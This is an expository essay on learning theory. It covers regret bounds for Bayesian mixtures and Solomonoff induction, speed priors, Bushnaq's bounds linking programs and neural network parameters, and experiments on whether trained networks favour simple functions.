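Consider all the hypotheses that predict a given process accurately enough for some purpose. Let W be their total weight in a mixture, and suppose that each of them loses at most L bits on the data. By domination, the mixture gives the data a probability of at least W × 2^(−L), so it loses at most L + log₂(1/W) bits. To keep its average extra loss below ε bits per prediction, it is enough to have

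n ≥ log₂(1/W) / ε

predictions. A bias is adequate for a process, a required accuracy and an amount of data if W is large enough to satisfy this condition.

The number of predictions needed grows only logarithmically as W shrinks, so W can be very small. If W is 2^(−100) and ε is 0.01, then 10,000 predictions are enough. Squaring W, to 2^(−200), only doubles that number. W is also the total weight of all the hypotheses that are accurate enough, so having more of them reduces the data needed. A million such hypotheses with a weight of 2^(−40) each have a combined weight of about 2^(−20), so a learner needs about half as much data as it would with only one of them.

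In the extreme case, every function has equal weight. In the oatmeal example, the bound then allows a loss of 8 bits over the eight kinds of bowl, compared with just under 4 bits for the unequal weights if one of the favoured rules is true. With 30 yes-or-no features instead of three, there are about a billion possible inputs, so each function has a weight of one in 2 to the power of a billion. The bound then allows a loss of about a billion bits, or one bit per input, which is no better than guessing.

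A similar rule holds for learners that choose one hypothesis instead of averaging. Goldblum and colleagues use it to show that one can choose among 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-out examples. If each model has a weight of one in 100 million, their formula implies that, with 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's error rate on new cases from the same source will exceed its error rate in the test by less than about 2.4 percentage points. (They give a looser figure of 3.4.)

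By this standard, a practical learner can do better than Solomonoff induction. Suppose the shortest accurate hypothesis about some process takes 10,000 bits to describe on a given universal machine, and so has a weight of about 2^(−10,000) in the universal prior. A learner designed for the field might give it a weight of 2^(−50), and its guarantee would then require 200 times less data. We can imagine such a learner for any describable process, since the right hypothesis could be built into it. But no single computable learner has an adequate bias for every computable process, so none can replace the universal prior everywhere.

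The definition also assumes that the learner can find and use the accurate hypotheses its bias favours, which may need far more computation than is available. It measures accuracy only on the data that actually arrive, so the learner that saw only inputs beginning with 0 counts as accurate because it predicted those perfectly.

### Why a learner cannot certify its own bias

Whether W is large enough depends on the learner's weights and on the process it predicts. The learner may have access to its own weights, but calculating W also requires knowing which hypotheses are accurate, and that is what the learner has to learn.

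After six bowls, the person with unequal weights is 94 per cent sure that the remaining hot kind is tasty. She would be just as sure if that kind were an exception to the rule, because she would have the same weights and the same six results. Any calculation she made from them, including an estimate of her own reliability, would give the same answer in both cases.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) makes a similar point about description languages. It defines a learner's correspondence with a process as the probability the learner gives to the true sequence of data. Someone can always rig a description language to favour one of the hypotheses that fit the data, so the data can't show that the learner started with the right language.

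Testing on held-out data provides evidence that people rightly rely on for most practical purposes, but its guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as the held-out ones. A poor result is also ambiguous. If a learner's loss stays at one bit per yes-or-no prediction, which is no better than guessing, it may have the wrong bias, or the labels may be random. No general method can prove that data have no short description, so the learner can't settle the question that way.

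Muhlstein also suggests that real learners so often have good biases because each learner starts from what earlier ones found out. Engineers choose a network's design after seeing which designs worked before, and their own expectations come from scientific training, culture and ultimately evolution. This may well explain why existing biases have suited the world so far, but whether they will suit new problems depends on how much those problems resemble the old ones.

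One advantage of the universal prior is that it gives a positive weight to every computable process. Its users therefore know in advance that, if the process generating their data is computable, enough data would correct their initial guesses. Someone using a narrower learner may have given the truth a weight of zero, which no amount of data can correct. But as Sterkenburg points out, citing Howson, the assumption that the process is computable is itself inductive. A computable approximation to the universal prior also loses the guarantee.

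Even with the exact prior, nobody can tell beforehand how much data will be enough, because that depends on the description length of an unknown process. The no-free-lunch theorem also still applies, so even Solomonoff induction guesses wrong half the time about the last two kinds of bowl, averaged equally over the four remaining functions. And the prior can give a hypothesis a positive weight that is too small to matter. If the shortest accurate hypothesis takes 10^18 bits to describe, and a person takes in 10^17 bits in a lifetime, the regret bound guarantees that person less than tossing a coin would.

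## Error bounds for time-limited programs and neural networks

A prior that gives slow programs less weight than the universal prior does, or no weight at all, is computable, and a regret bound still holds against fast programs. A similar bound holds for a neural network if the learner averages over all possible settings of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training normally fixes at one value each.

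### The speed prior

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed a computable alternative to the universal prior. *The New AI* motivates it by arguing that if a machine computes everything we observe, that machine probably has limited resources. The total probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute should therefore be at most proportional to 1/t.

The speed prior comes from running all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. A program adds to the weight of the data in every phase in which it prints them, but adds less in later phases. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a program's total contribution is 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor, where t is the number of steps it needs to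 print the data. They also propose a variant with contribution 2^(−|p|)/t, which halves if the running time doubles or the program grows by one bit.

Suppose a 20-bit program takes about a million steps (2^20) to print the data, while a 30-bit program takes about a thousand (2^10). The universal prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. The variant gives both programs a weight of 2^(−40). Schmidhuber's version counts length twice, so it again gives the shorter program roughly 1,024 times the weight.

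The usual argument from domination now gives a regret bound that depends on running time. If a program p prints the data in t steps, a predictor using the variant loses at most |p| + log₂ t bits. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n³ steps to print n bits, the bound is about 1,060 bits after a million predictions, compared with 1,000 for the universal prior. If the program takes 2^n steps, the time penalty alone is n bits, which is as much as a predictor would lose by giving each bit probability 1/2, so the bound is useful only for data that some fast program can generate.

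Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for processes that involve chance. It requires that some program can calculate the probability of any n bits of data to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The variant's expected regret then grows at most in proportion to log n. The earlier bound on wrong guesses still holds, but D now grows like log n instead of staying fixed. That bound is 2D + 2√(LD) more than the L mistakes made by someone who knows the process.

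For Schmidhuber's version, the proof covers only sequences that a program generates without randomness. To print a particular record of n coin tosses, a program almost always has to contain the tosses, which takes about n bits. Because this version counts program length twice, the proof guarantees the record a probability of only about 2^(−2n). The bound therefore allows a loss of two bits per toss, while giving each outcome a probability of one half loses only one. Filan and colleagues suspect that the better result is false for this version, but they leave the question open.

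Both priors are computable to any desired accuracy. After k phases, the missing part of Schmidhuber's prior is at most 2^(−k), the kind of known error that gjm's suggestion was meant to provide. Filan and colleagues describe methods that take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant. They prove that no method can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all data. If one could, Putnam's construction would yield a sequence that has a polynomial-time program but on which the predictor is always wrong, contradicting the loss bound. When the data have a polynomial-time program, Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time and the variant takes exponential time. Schmidhuber's version is easier to compute but has the weaker guarantee.

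Fixing limits in advance can make a predictor faster. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee covers only processes within a time limit that the user has chosen, whereas the speed prior does not require the user to choose one.

Penalising slow programs is a substantive assumption about the world. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* argues that only continuations with fast programs remain probable as data accumulate. *The New AI* applies this to physics and predicts that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, and that apparently random events such as radioactive decay come from a fast pseudo-random generator. Someone forecasting sales can use a speed prior without believing any of this, because the regret bound doesn't depend on how the data arose.

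### Programs with limited time and memory

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, imposes hard limits on time and memory instead of a gradual penalty. His learner predicts a yes-or-no label for each input in a series and sees the correct label before moving on to the next. Its hypotheses are all strings of T bits, which it runs as programs on a universal machine that stops after a fixed number of steps or when it runs out of memory. Each program outputs a probability for the label.

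The learner favours short programs even though all the strings start with equal weight. A program of C bits can ignore the rest of the string, so it gets 2^(−C) of the total weight, just as it does when coin tosses supply the input. Bushnaq reports that many people who know the theory well are unaware that the preference for simplicity can arise without being added to the prior.

From here the argument is the same as for any mixture. For every program that fits within the limits,

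learner's expected total loss ≤ program's description length + program's expected total loss.

If a 3,000-bit program loses 0.2 bits per label, it will lose 20,000 bits on 100,000 labels, and the learner will lose at most 3,000 more, or 23,000 in total.

The process that generates the labels need not fit within the limits. Tomorrow's weather depends on more air molecules than any computer could track, but a much smaller program can still forecast rain fairly well. The bound compares the learner's error with that program's. It replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that some efficient program predicts well, which can also fail. If the labels come from a good cipher, no efficient program predicts them much better than random guessing, and the bound allows a loss of about one bit per label. Bushnaq observes that practical amounts of computation are enough for many real prediction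 problems, but says he does not know why.

Changing the universal machine adds the length of a translator program to the bound, as it did for Solomonoff induction, but now the new machine also needs extra time to simulate the old one. A program that took t steps may take a constant multiple of t log₂ t steps, which is about 20 million times the constant when t is a million. Memory use grows by a constant factor. If the new machine's limits are too tight for this, a good predictor may not finish in time, and the bound then no longer applies to it.

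The limits apply to each program separately, so they don't make the learner practical. With T = 300, the learner would have to run more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### From programs to network parameters

Moving from programs to neural networks mainly means replacing a count of strings with a volume. If a network has two parameters, each between −1 and 1, its possible settings form a square, and a Bayesian learner might start by spreading its probability evenly over that square. With a billion parameters, the settings form a billion-dimensional cube, but the procedure is the same. The learner then predicts with a mixture of all the settings.

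Let the reference network be a setting that predicts well. Bushnaq counts a setting as computing nearly the same function if, for every possible input and either label, the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to that label differs from the reference network's by at most a tolerance ε. Let V be the fraction of the cube that these settings occupy.

On N labels, each of the close settings loses at most Nε bits more than the reference network. With V as the total weight of the accurate hypotheses, the bound behind the earlier definition of an adequate bias becomes

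learner's expected total loss ≤ −log₂ V + Nε + reference network's expected total loss.

The term −log₂ V replaces description length. It is the number of bits needed to specify the reference network to within the tolerance.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose V is 2^(−5,000) for a tolerance of 0.001 bits. On 100,000 labels the learner's overhead is at most 5,000 + 100 = 5,100 bits, or 0.051 bits per label. A stricter tolerance makes V smaller, so it lowers the bound only when there are many labels. The table also includes a tolerance of 0.0001 bits, for which V is assumed to be 2^(−6,000).

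| Labels | Overhead per label, tolerance 0.001 | Overhead per label, tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 bits | 6.0 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.051 bits | 0.060 bits |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0015 bits | 0.0007 bits |

With 1,000 labels the guarantee is worthless, since tossing a coin loses only one bit per label.

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If a network has a billion parameters and each must lie within a particular 256th of its range, −log₂ V is 8 billion bits. But if most parameters can take any value without affecting the output, −log₂ V may be only a few thousand bits. A huge network can therefore have a useful guarantee if good predictors occupy a large enough share of its parameter space.

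Bushnaq derived the bound mainly because it makes no assumption about how the inputs arise. Many results in learning theory require inputs drawn independently from one distribution. His example is a classifier that learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then must label photographs of animals indoors. The bound covers both sets of photographs together, provided the reference network predicts well on both.

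This bound is weaker than it may sound. It limits the total overhead but not when the overhead occurs, so much of it could come just after the move indoors. The learner also has to keep updating on the indoor labels, whereas engineers often stop training a network before putting it to use. And the close settings have to match the reference network on every possible input, which may make V very small. Bushnaq notes that leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can give a better bound.

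### The link to singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, the "SLT" in Bushnaq's title, is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks and similar models. It also measures the fraction of parameter space that predicts well, but it counts a parameter setting if its average loss on inputs from the training source exceeds that of the true probabilities by less than ε. Bushnaq's test requires the setting to agree on every input with a reference network, which may itself be imperfect.

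In the standard theory, minus the logarithm of the fraction grows like λ log₂(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrinks, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance therefore adds about λ bits. With N labels, the tolerance is set in proportion to 1/N, so the total overhead grows roughly like λ log₂ N. If λ were 50, the overhead for a million labels would be about 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per label, and doubling the number of labels would add only 50 bits. These results assume independent inputs from one source and, strictly speaking, unlimited data, although Bushnaq says they hold fairly well in practice for finite data.

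Researchers estimate the learning coefficient of real networks by sampling settings near a trained one. Bushnaq asks whether the same technique could estimate his −log₂ V, and whether that quantity also grows in proportion to log₂(1/ε). He guesses that it will usually be smaller than its counterpart in the standard theory, but his definitions imply that it can't be smaller when the reference network gives the true probabilities. Any setting that passes on every input also passes on average, so V is at most the corresponding fraction in the standard theory.

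### Translating between programs and networks

These bounds would be more informative if a short program always corresponded to a large region of parameter space. Bushnaq states two conjectures, one for each direction of translation.

According to the first bound, a learner that averages over programs does nearly as well as one that averages over a network's parameters. Its overhead is at most −log₂ V, plus the length of a program that describes the network's architecture, plus a small amount per label for the tolerance and rounding. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision.

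The second conjecture reverses the roles and compares a learner that averages over network parameters with any program within the limits. The learner's overhead would be at most the sum of the program's description length, a fixed term for making the network imitate the program's machine, and Nε. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with a neural network would be almost like switching from one programming language to another.

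Bushnaq thinks the second is probably false for arbitrary architectures. In his proofs, a neural network is any family of functions with adjustable parameters, which includes polynomials. A uniform prior over a polynomial's coefficients is unlikely to behave like a uniform prior over programs.

The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory. These include recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in, and transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough, but he could not complete the proof. A universal machine never reads the unused bits at the end of a program, but a network's unused parameters still take part in the calculation, and it is hard to ensure that they don't interfere, whatever their values. His attempts always multiplied the description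 length by a factor greater than one.

Such a factor would matter much more than a fixed number of extra bits for translation. If it were 2, a program's weight might fall from 2^(−1,000) among programs to 2^(−2,000) among networks, and the gap would widen for longer programs. Bushnaq doesn't know whether a cleverer construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

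Some evidence suggests that parameter space favours functions that are simple in a narrower sense. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues about wide feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction through layers. In these networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. Narrow networks are similar to small electronic circuits, but a short program may use a loop that a small circuit cannot imitate. It is unknown whether the result extends to all short programs.

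### Weight norms and transformer codes

Another approach looks for the smallest network that computes a function, instead of measuring how much of parameter space does so. A network's weights are the parameters that multiply its internal signals, and their norm is a measure of their overall size, such as the sum of their squares. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so favours a small norm. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates this norm to description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity.

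The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and gain an extra unit of working memory each time. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ and stay below a fixed size. Measured in suitable units, the smallest norm of a network that computes a given function is then approximately

K / log₂ K,

where K is the function's description length in bits. The ratio between the two sides approaches one as K grows.

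The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. No nonzero weight can be smaller than δ, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights. If there are k of them, listing their positions takes about log₂ k bits each, and a short program can simulate the network from that list. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries in a large table of weights, and adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. The position of each nonzero entry encodes about log₂ K bits.

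The agreement may be poor at realistic sizes. For a million-bit string, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, but the table sizes chosen in the proof would require about 375,000 nonzero entries. Better table sizes might require fewer, and the theorem only concerns the limit.

Musat concludes that the best possible result of training with weight decay compresses the data nearly as well as the best combination of a program and a list of corrections. This conclusion assumes that the strength of the weight decay suits the complexity of the task, and again holds only in the limit. The norm of the weights also bounds the error rate on new cases from the same source. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, but it includes an unspecified constant.

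Knowing the smallest norm is not enough to establish Bushnaq's second conjecture, because a Bayesian learner's guarantee depends on the total probability of good weight settings. Musat tried to extend the theorem in that direction, with mostly negative results. Suppose one draws every weight of a looped transformer independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow. If the average number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If that average approaches a finite number, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case might still produce a reasonable prior over programs.

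Results for other architectures use narrower measures of simplicity than program length. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies discrete networks that correspond to formulas of the type "(hot and bright) or (cold and smelly)". For these networks, the smallest norm corresponds to the length of the shortest such formula, and the prior over functions exponentially favours short formulas. But a function with a short program can have a very long formula. A one-line program can check whether an odd number of 20 features are present, while a formula of this type needs 524,288 clauses. For residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, Arthur Jacot relates a particular norm to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function, under certain assumptions.

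Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, design their own prior over weights. They set most of a transformer's weights so that it acts as an interpreter for a universal machine, and store the program in numbers that the transformer reads before its input. Their prior assigns probability 2^(−|z|) to the setting for each program z and zero to all other settings. The total description length of the best network and the data is then within a constant of what the best program of the same kind could achieve, provided the transformer has enough layers and memory to run that program. As the limits on layers and memory rise, the total approaches the best possible description length, up to a constant.

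This prior avoids Bushnaq's difficulty with unused parameters by fixing their values. But someone has to design the interpreter and put it into the prior, whereas Bushnaq wanted to know whether an even spread over ordinary parameters would favour short programs without such help. Shaw and colleagues also prove that more flexible priors can have the same guarantee, including one that suits gradient descent because the objective varies smoothly with the weights. They caution that the constant may be large compared with a real dataset, and that making a transformer imitate a universal machine step by step wastes its ability to do many calculations at once.

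### Bayesian averages and trained networks

Bushnaq's bound applies to a learner that makes exact Bayesian updates over the whole parameter space. Gradient descent produces a single parameter setting, which may lie outside the region that gives the Bayesian learner its guarantee, even if it fits the training labels just as well. If V is 2^(−5,000), the 5,100-bit bound in the example holds for the Bayesian average regardless of how the trained network behaves on new inputs.

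Extending the guarantee to trained networks would require showing that their predictions are close to the Bayesian average, or proving a separate bound for gradient descent. Mingard argues that training approximates Bayesian inference for very wide networks, but finds that the approximation fails when networks learn new internal features, which accounts for much of their usefulness. Buzaglo's result about volumes concerns settings found by random search, and its consequences for practical training methods are unknown.

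The theorems about norms and codes have a similar limitation, since they describe the best setting, which training may not find. It is unclear whether ordinary training minimises the norm in Jacot's result, and Musat's theorem does not cover the training process. Shaw and colleagues tested the problem directly on a task that a simple algorithm can solve. They built a highly compressible network by hand that generalised well, and their objective correctly favoured it. But standard training methods, starting from random weights, failed to find solutions of that kind.

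## Whether trained networks favour simple functions

For small networks, researchers can measure the bias towards simple functions directly instead of proving bounds on it. They set a network's parameters at random, record the function it computes, and repeat this millions of times. A function's prior probability is the share of random settings that produce it, much like the share V of parameter space in Bushnaq's bound. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured this in 2019 and found that a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises. They argued that this helps explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still predict well. But they could not vary the bias much, so some other property of the networks might explain the good predictions.

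### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken networks' bias towards simple functions. Their networks take seven yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The networks have ten layers of 40 units, which is enough to compute every one.

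Mingard and colleagues score a function's complexity by writing its 128 answers in a fixed order and applying a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind zip files. This compression saves space wherever part of the string repeats an earlier part. The score is very low for a function that always answers no and almost always high for answers chosen by coin toss.

They draw each network's weights from a bell curve and vary its spread. In networks built from one type of unit, called tanh, a large spread produces what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Simple functions are still more likely than complex ones there, but by a smaller margin. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random networks at each setting and concentrated on spreads of 1 and 8. (Networks with the more common ReLU units behave much like tanh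 networks with a spread of 1, whatever their own spread.)

They then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until all 64 answers were right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. On simple targets, the networks that started with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than those that started with a spread of 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. With a spread of 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, while with a spread of 8, training usually found functions more complex than the target.

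### Why a slightly weaker preference fails

A spread of 8 still leaves a strong preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions remain about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this isn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The networks with a spread of 1 come close to this.

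The table compares that case with an invented one in which the probability falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K).

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Total weight at 2^(−K) each | Total weight at 2^(−0.8K) each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^6 | 1 | 16 |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1 | about 1,000,000 |

If probability falls at the slower rate, any single function of complexity 20 is still about 2^64 times as likely as any single function of complexity 100. But a random network is about 65,000 times as likely to compute one of the functions of complexity 100 as one of the functions of complexity 20.

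Training data rule out most bad functions but may leave too many. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a chance of 0.9^64, or about 0.1 per cent, of fitting 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues used this kind of calculation to predict how complex the functions learned in training would be. At each level of complexity, they took the five functions with the fewest errors, averaged their chances of fitting the training data, and multiplied the average by the level's total prior probability. The predicted spread of complexities closely matched that of 1,000 trained networks, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The prediction doesn't use the training algorithm, which suggests that gradient descent added little bias of its own in this setting.

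In another test, they discarded every function above a complexity ceiling. A learner that chose at random among the remaining functions made more errors as the ceiling rose. Once the ceiling was high enough to include the target, it made little difference to networks with a spread of 1, because they rarely found complex functions. Their mild preference for simple functions had the same effect as a strict limit, without anyone having to know where to set it. In 10,000 runs, these networks never found a solution with a complexity score much above 70, while networks with a spread of 8 never found one much below 70.

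Mingard and colleagues also tried larger networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. A wider initial spread again led to more errors, as did adding layers. When they corrupted a quarter or a half of the training labels for the digits, which makes the target more complex, the gap between the two kinds of network narrowed. But these networks are too big for the probability calculation, so the explanation rests on their similarity to the small ones. That matters because the initial spread may also affect things other than simplicity, such as how easily a network trains. The successful prediction makes such alternative explanations less plausible for the seven-feature networks.

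The researchers could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger than usual, so these experiments don't show whether the usual strength is best. They also expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds.

Mingard's thesis describes the prior without using a complexity score, by ranking all the functions from most to least probable. In the networks he studied, a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law, so the thousandth function is a thousandth as likely as the first. This is closely related to the cancellation above. If about 2^K functions are simpler than a given function of complexity K, its rank is about 2^K and its probability is proportional to 2^(−K). Mingard proves that a prior of this shape is necessary for efficient learning, and argues that the universal prior approaches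 the same shape.

Zipf's law describes how fast the probabilities fall with rank, not which functions are most probable. Randomly reassigning the probabilities among the functions could make the learner useless on real data, yet the law would still hold.

### Whether gradient descent follows the prior

The calculation for the small networks treated training as a random draw from the functions that fit the data, in proportion to their prior probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had tested that assumption on more realistic tasks. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step.)

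In the main experiment, the researchers trained a million networks, each with two layers of 1,024 units, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They started each network from different random values, stopped training when it first labelled every training image correctly, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even, and a network this large can probably produce all of them while still fitting the training data.

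The Bayesian side of the comparison used a million labellings drawn from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that gives the exact Bayesian answer for infinitely wide networks. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.70 per cent of the training results and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. The two methods' probabilities for a shared labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average probability of all the labellings is about 10^(−30). The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong on average, and the Bayesian draws 1.61 per cent.

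Mingard and colleagues found similar but sometimes looser agreement when they used other versions of gradient descent, or trained networks on pictures of clothing, film reviews or radar data. They conclude that a network's bias comes mainly from its structure, and that the details of training have smaller effects.

Because a million runs can reveal only the common labellings, Mingard and colleagues can only conjecture that gradient descent avoids bad labellings as strongly as the Bayesian calculation implies. They also used wide networks, for which the Gaussian process should be a good approximation. Wenzel and colleagues, whom they cite, found larger differences using another approximation for networks of finite width. The correspondence between networks and Gaussian processes breaks down when networks learn new internal features (see the previous section).

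Where it does hold, part of the guarantee for mixtures carries over to a single trained network. Suppose a learner labels each input using a new function, drawn at random from those that fit the data so far, in proportion to their prior probabilities. Its chance of being right is the probability p that the mixture gives to the correct label. Its chance of a mistake, 1 − p, is never more than −ln p, the mixture's log loss in natural logarithms. If the mixture's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 693, however many labels it predicts.

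So a random draw can replace exact averaging for counting mistakes. But to use the result as it stands, engineers would have to retrain the network from new random values after every label. The draw also gives an answer without a probability, so a single mistake would make the log loss infinite.

### Training on the output of random programs

In the experiments so far, the preference for simplicity came from the network, but it can also come from the training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the output of random programs run on a universal machine.

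The output of random programs follows the universal prior, and no predictor beats the true probabilities on average. A network trained on enough of this output should therefore come to predict as Solomonoff induction does, if it can represent those predictions and training finds them. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. They also had to limit their programs, written in a language with seven instructions, to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output.

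They compared transformers with several kinds of recurrent network, including the LSTM (long short-term memory), each in three sizes. They trained separate networks on the program data, on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on Markov sources in which the number of relevant past symbols varies. Larger networks generally did better on all three kinds of data.

For the Markov sources, an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched its performance on sequences of 256 symbols. Nobody had programmed them to average hypotheses, so this is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a predictor that behaves like a mixture. But the mixture covers only a narrow class of sources that the researchers chose, and the networks were trained on data from that class.

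The program data has no exact answer to compare the networks against. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used the length of the program that had produced each sequence, after removing redundant instructions, as an upper limit on the loss of an ideal predictor. All the networks beat this limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the limit is loose, because it counts a single program and ignores any others with the same output, including shorter ones that nobody has found. The networks could therefore beat it and still be far from the ideal.

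The results on longer sequences are less encouraging. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers did badly, while the LSTMs coped much better. The researchers attribute the transformers' poor results mainly to positional encodings, the signals that mark each symbol's position in the sequence. Whatever the cause, a predictor that had found the program behind a sequence should not fail because the sequence is longer than those it was trained on.

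Grau-Moya and colleagues also took networks trained on program data and tested them on the other two kinds of data. The transformers did best on the algorithmic tasks and the LSTMs on the Markov sources. They call this transfer remarkable in the paper's conclusion, but in the caption to the results they say the transformers were only slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks than a predictor that guesses uniformly at random. Some patterns carried over, but this is weak evidence for a universal method of prediction.

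One reason may be that random programs rarely do anything people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that one can make useful programs more likely without losing universality, and their adjustment raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. But changing the odds this way amounts to switching to another universal machine, as does biasing the coin that supplies a machine's input.

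### The case for transformers as approximations

Large language models train mostly on human writing rather than the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that such a model's ability to pick up new tasks from examples in its input may still be a sign that it roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, turn this into several hypotheses, including that transformers, when running, approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than other predictors do, and that gradient descent approximates it during training.

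Young and Witbrock offer two main pieces of evidence. First, neural networks can imitate any computer if they have enough memory and precision, and a recurrent network with as few as 1,058 units can imitate a universal machine. Second, experiments on the "lottery ticket hypothesis" suggest that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that, when trained alone, can do about as well as the whole network. They infer that a large random network contains something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the relevant ones, much as conditioning does.

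This evidence mostly concerns the range of hypotheses a network can represent. A network that can imitate any program need not favour short ones, and it could contain a good subnetwork even if training doesn't weigh that subnetwork against its rivals as Bayes' rule requires. Young and Witbrock also suggest that the average of the weights of networks that imitate different programs might represent a mixture of those programs. They acknowledge the problem that all the programs would have to track their progress in the same units.

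Young and Witbrock list other evidence against their hypotheses. Delétang and colleagues found that transformers generalise well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory but do worse on tasks that need a more powerful model of computation. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, which restricts how much they can remember. Young and Witbrock also cite experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues in which transformers failed on long sequences, but suspect that a different positional encoding might have helped.

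A weaker hypothesis is that transformers resemble mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. This fits the evidence better, including a result by Liu and colleagues that transformers can learn to simulate such automata in far fewer steps than the automata themselves take. But a mixture of these machines covers much less than the universal prior does, so any regret bound would hold only against other automata.

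### What the resemblance amounts to

Mingard, Rees and colleagues make only cautious claims about how neural networks relate to Solomonoff induction. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, they left open whether the connection is "superficial or profound". A supplement to the published version describes the two as qualitatively similar, in that both allow every hypothesis in principle and favour simpler ones exponentially.

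Others draw stronger conclusions from this similarity. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of Goldblum's paper on the no-free-lunch theorem, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity can explain much of what seems puzzling about neural networks. Some researchers describe deep learning as program synthesis, in which training in effect searches for a short program that accounts for the data. This claim is stronger than Wilson's because it depends on the link between short programs and large regions of parameter space that Bushnaq could not prove.

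Sterkenburg accepts that the measurements by Mingard and colleagues are interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating the networks' prior as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues found a prior resembling that of a popular compression algorithm, and every computable predictor has a simplicity bias by some such measure. In a footnote, Sterkenburg suggests that the remarks about Solomonoff induction may be just "decorative prose", a phrase he takes from a 2025 paper on Occam's razor by Keinath-Esmail and Louis. Louis also co-wrote the work Sterkenburg is criticising.

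The small size of the main experiment supports his objection. Its functions are strings of only 128 bits, and Lattimore and Hutter estimate that the constants that depend on the universal machine may be at least that large. Changing the machine could therefore alter the functions' order of simplicity almost completely, so at this scale there is no definite universal ranking for the networks to match.

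Mingard and colleagues can reply that other complexity measures gave similar results, which makes the finding more robust than if it rested on one algorithm. But practical compression algorithms miss some of the same patterns. A short program can generate millions of bits that look random, and a zip program will hardly shrink them. The universal prior gives such a sequence far more weight than a typical list of coin tosses, while a prior based on ordinary compression gives the two about the same weight. Mingard also finds in his thesis that networks generalise badly on the odd-number check from the previous section, even though a very short program can compute it.

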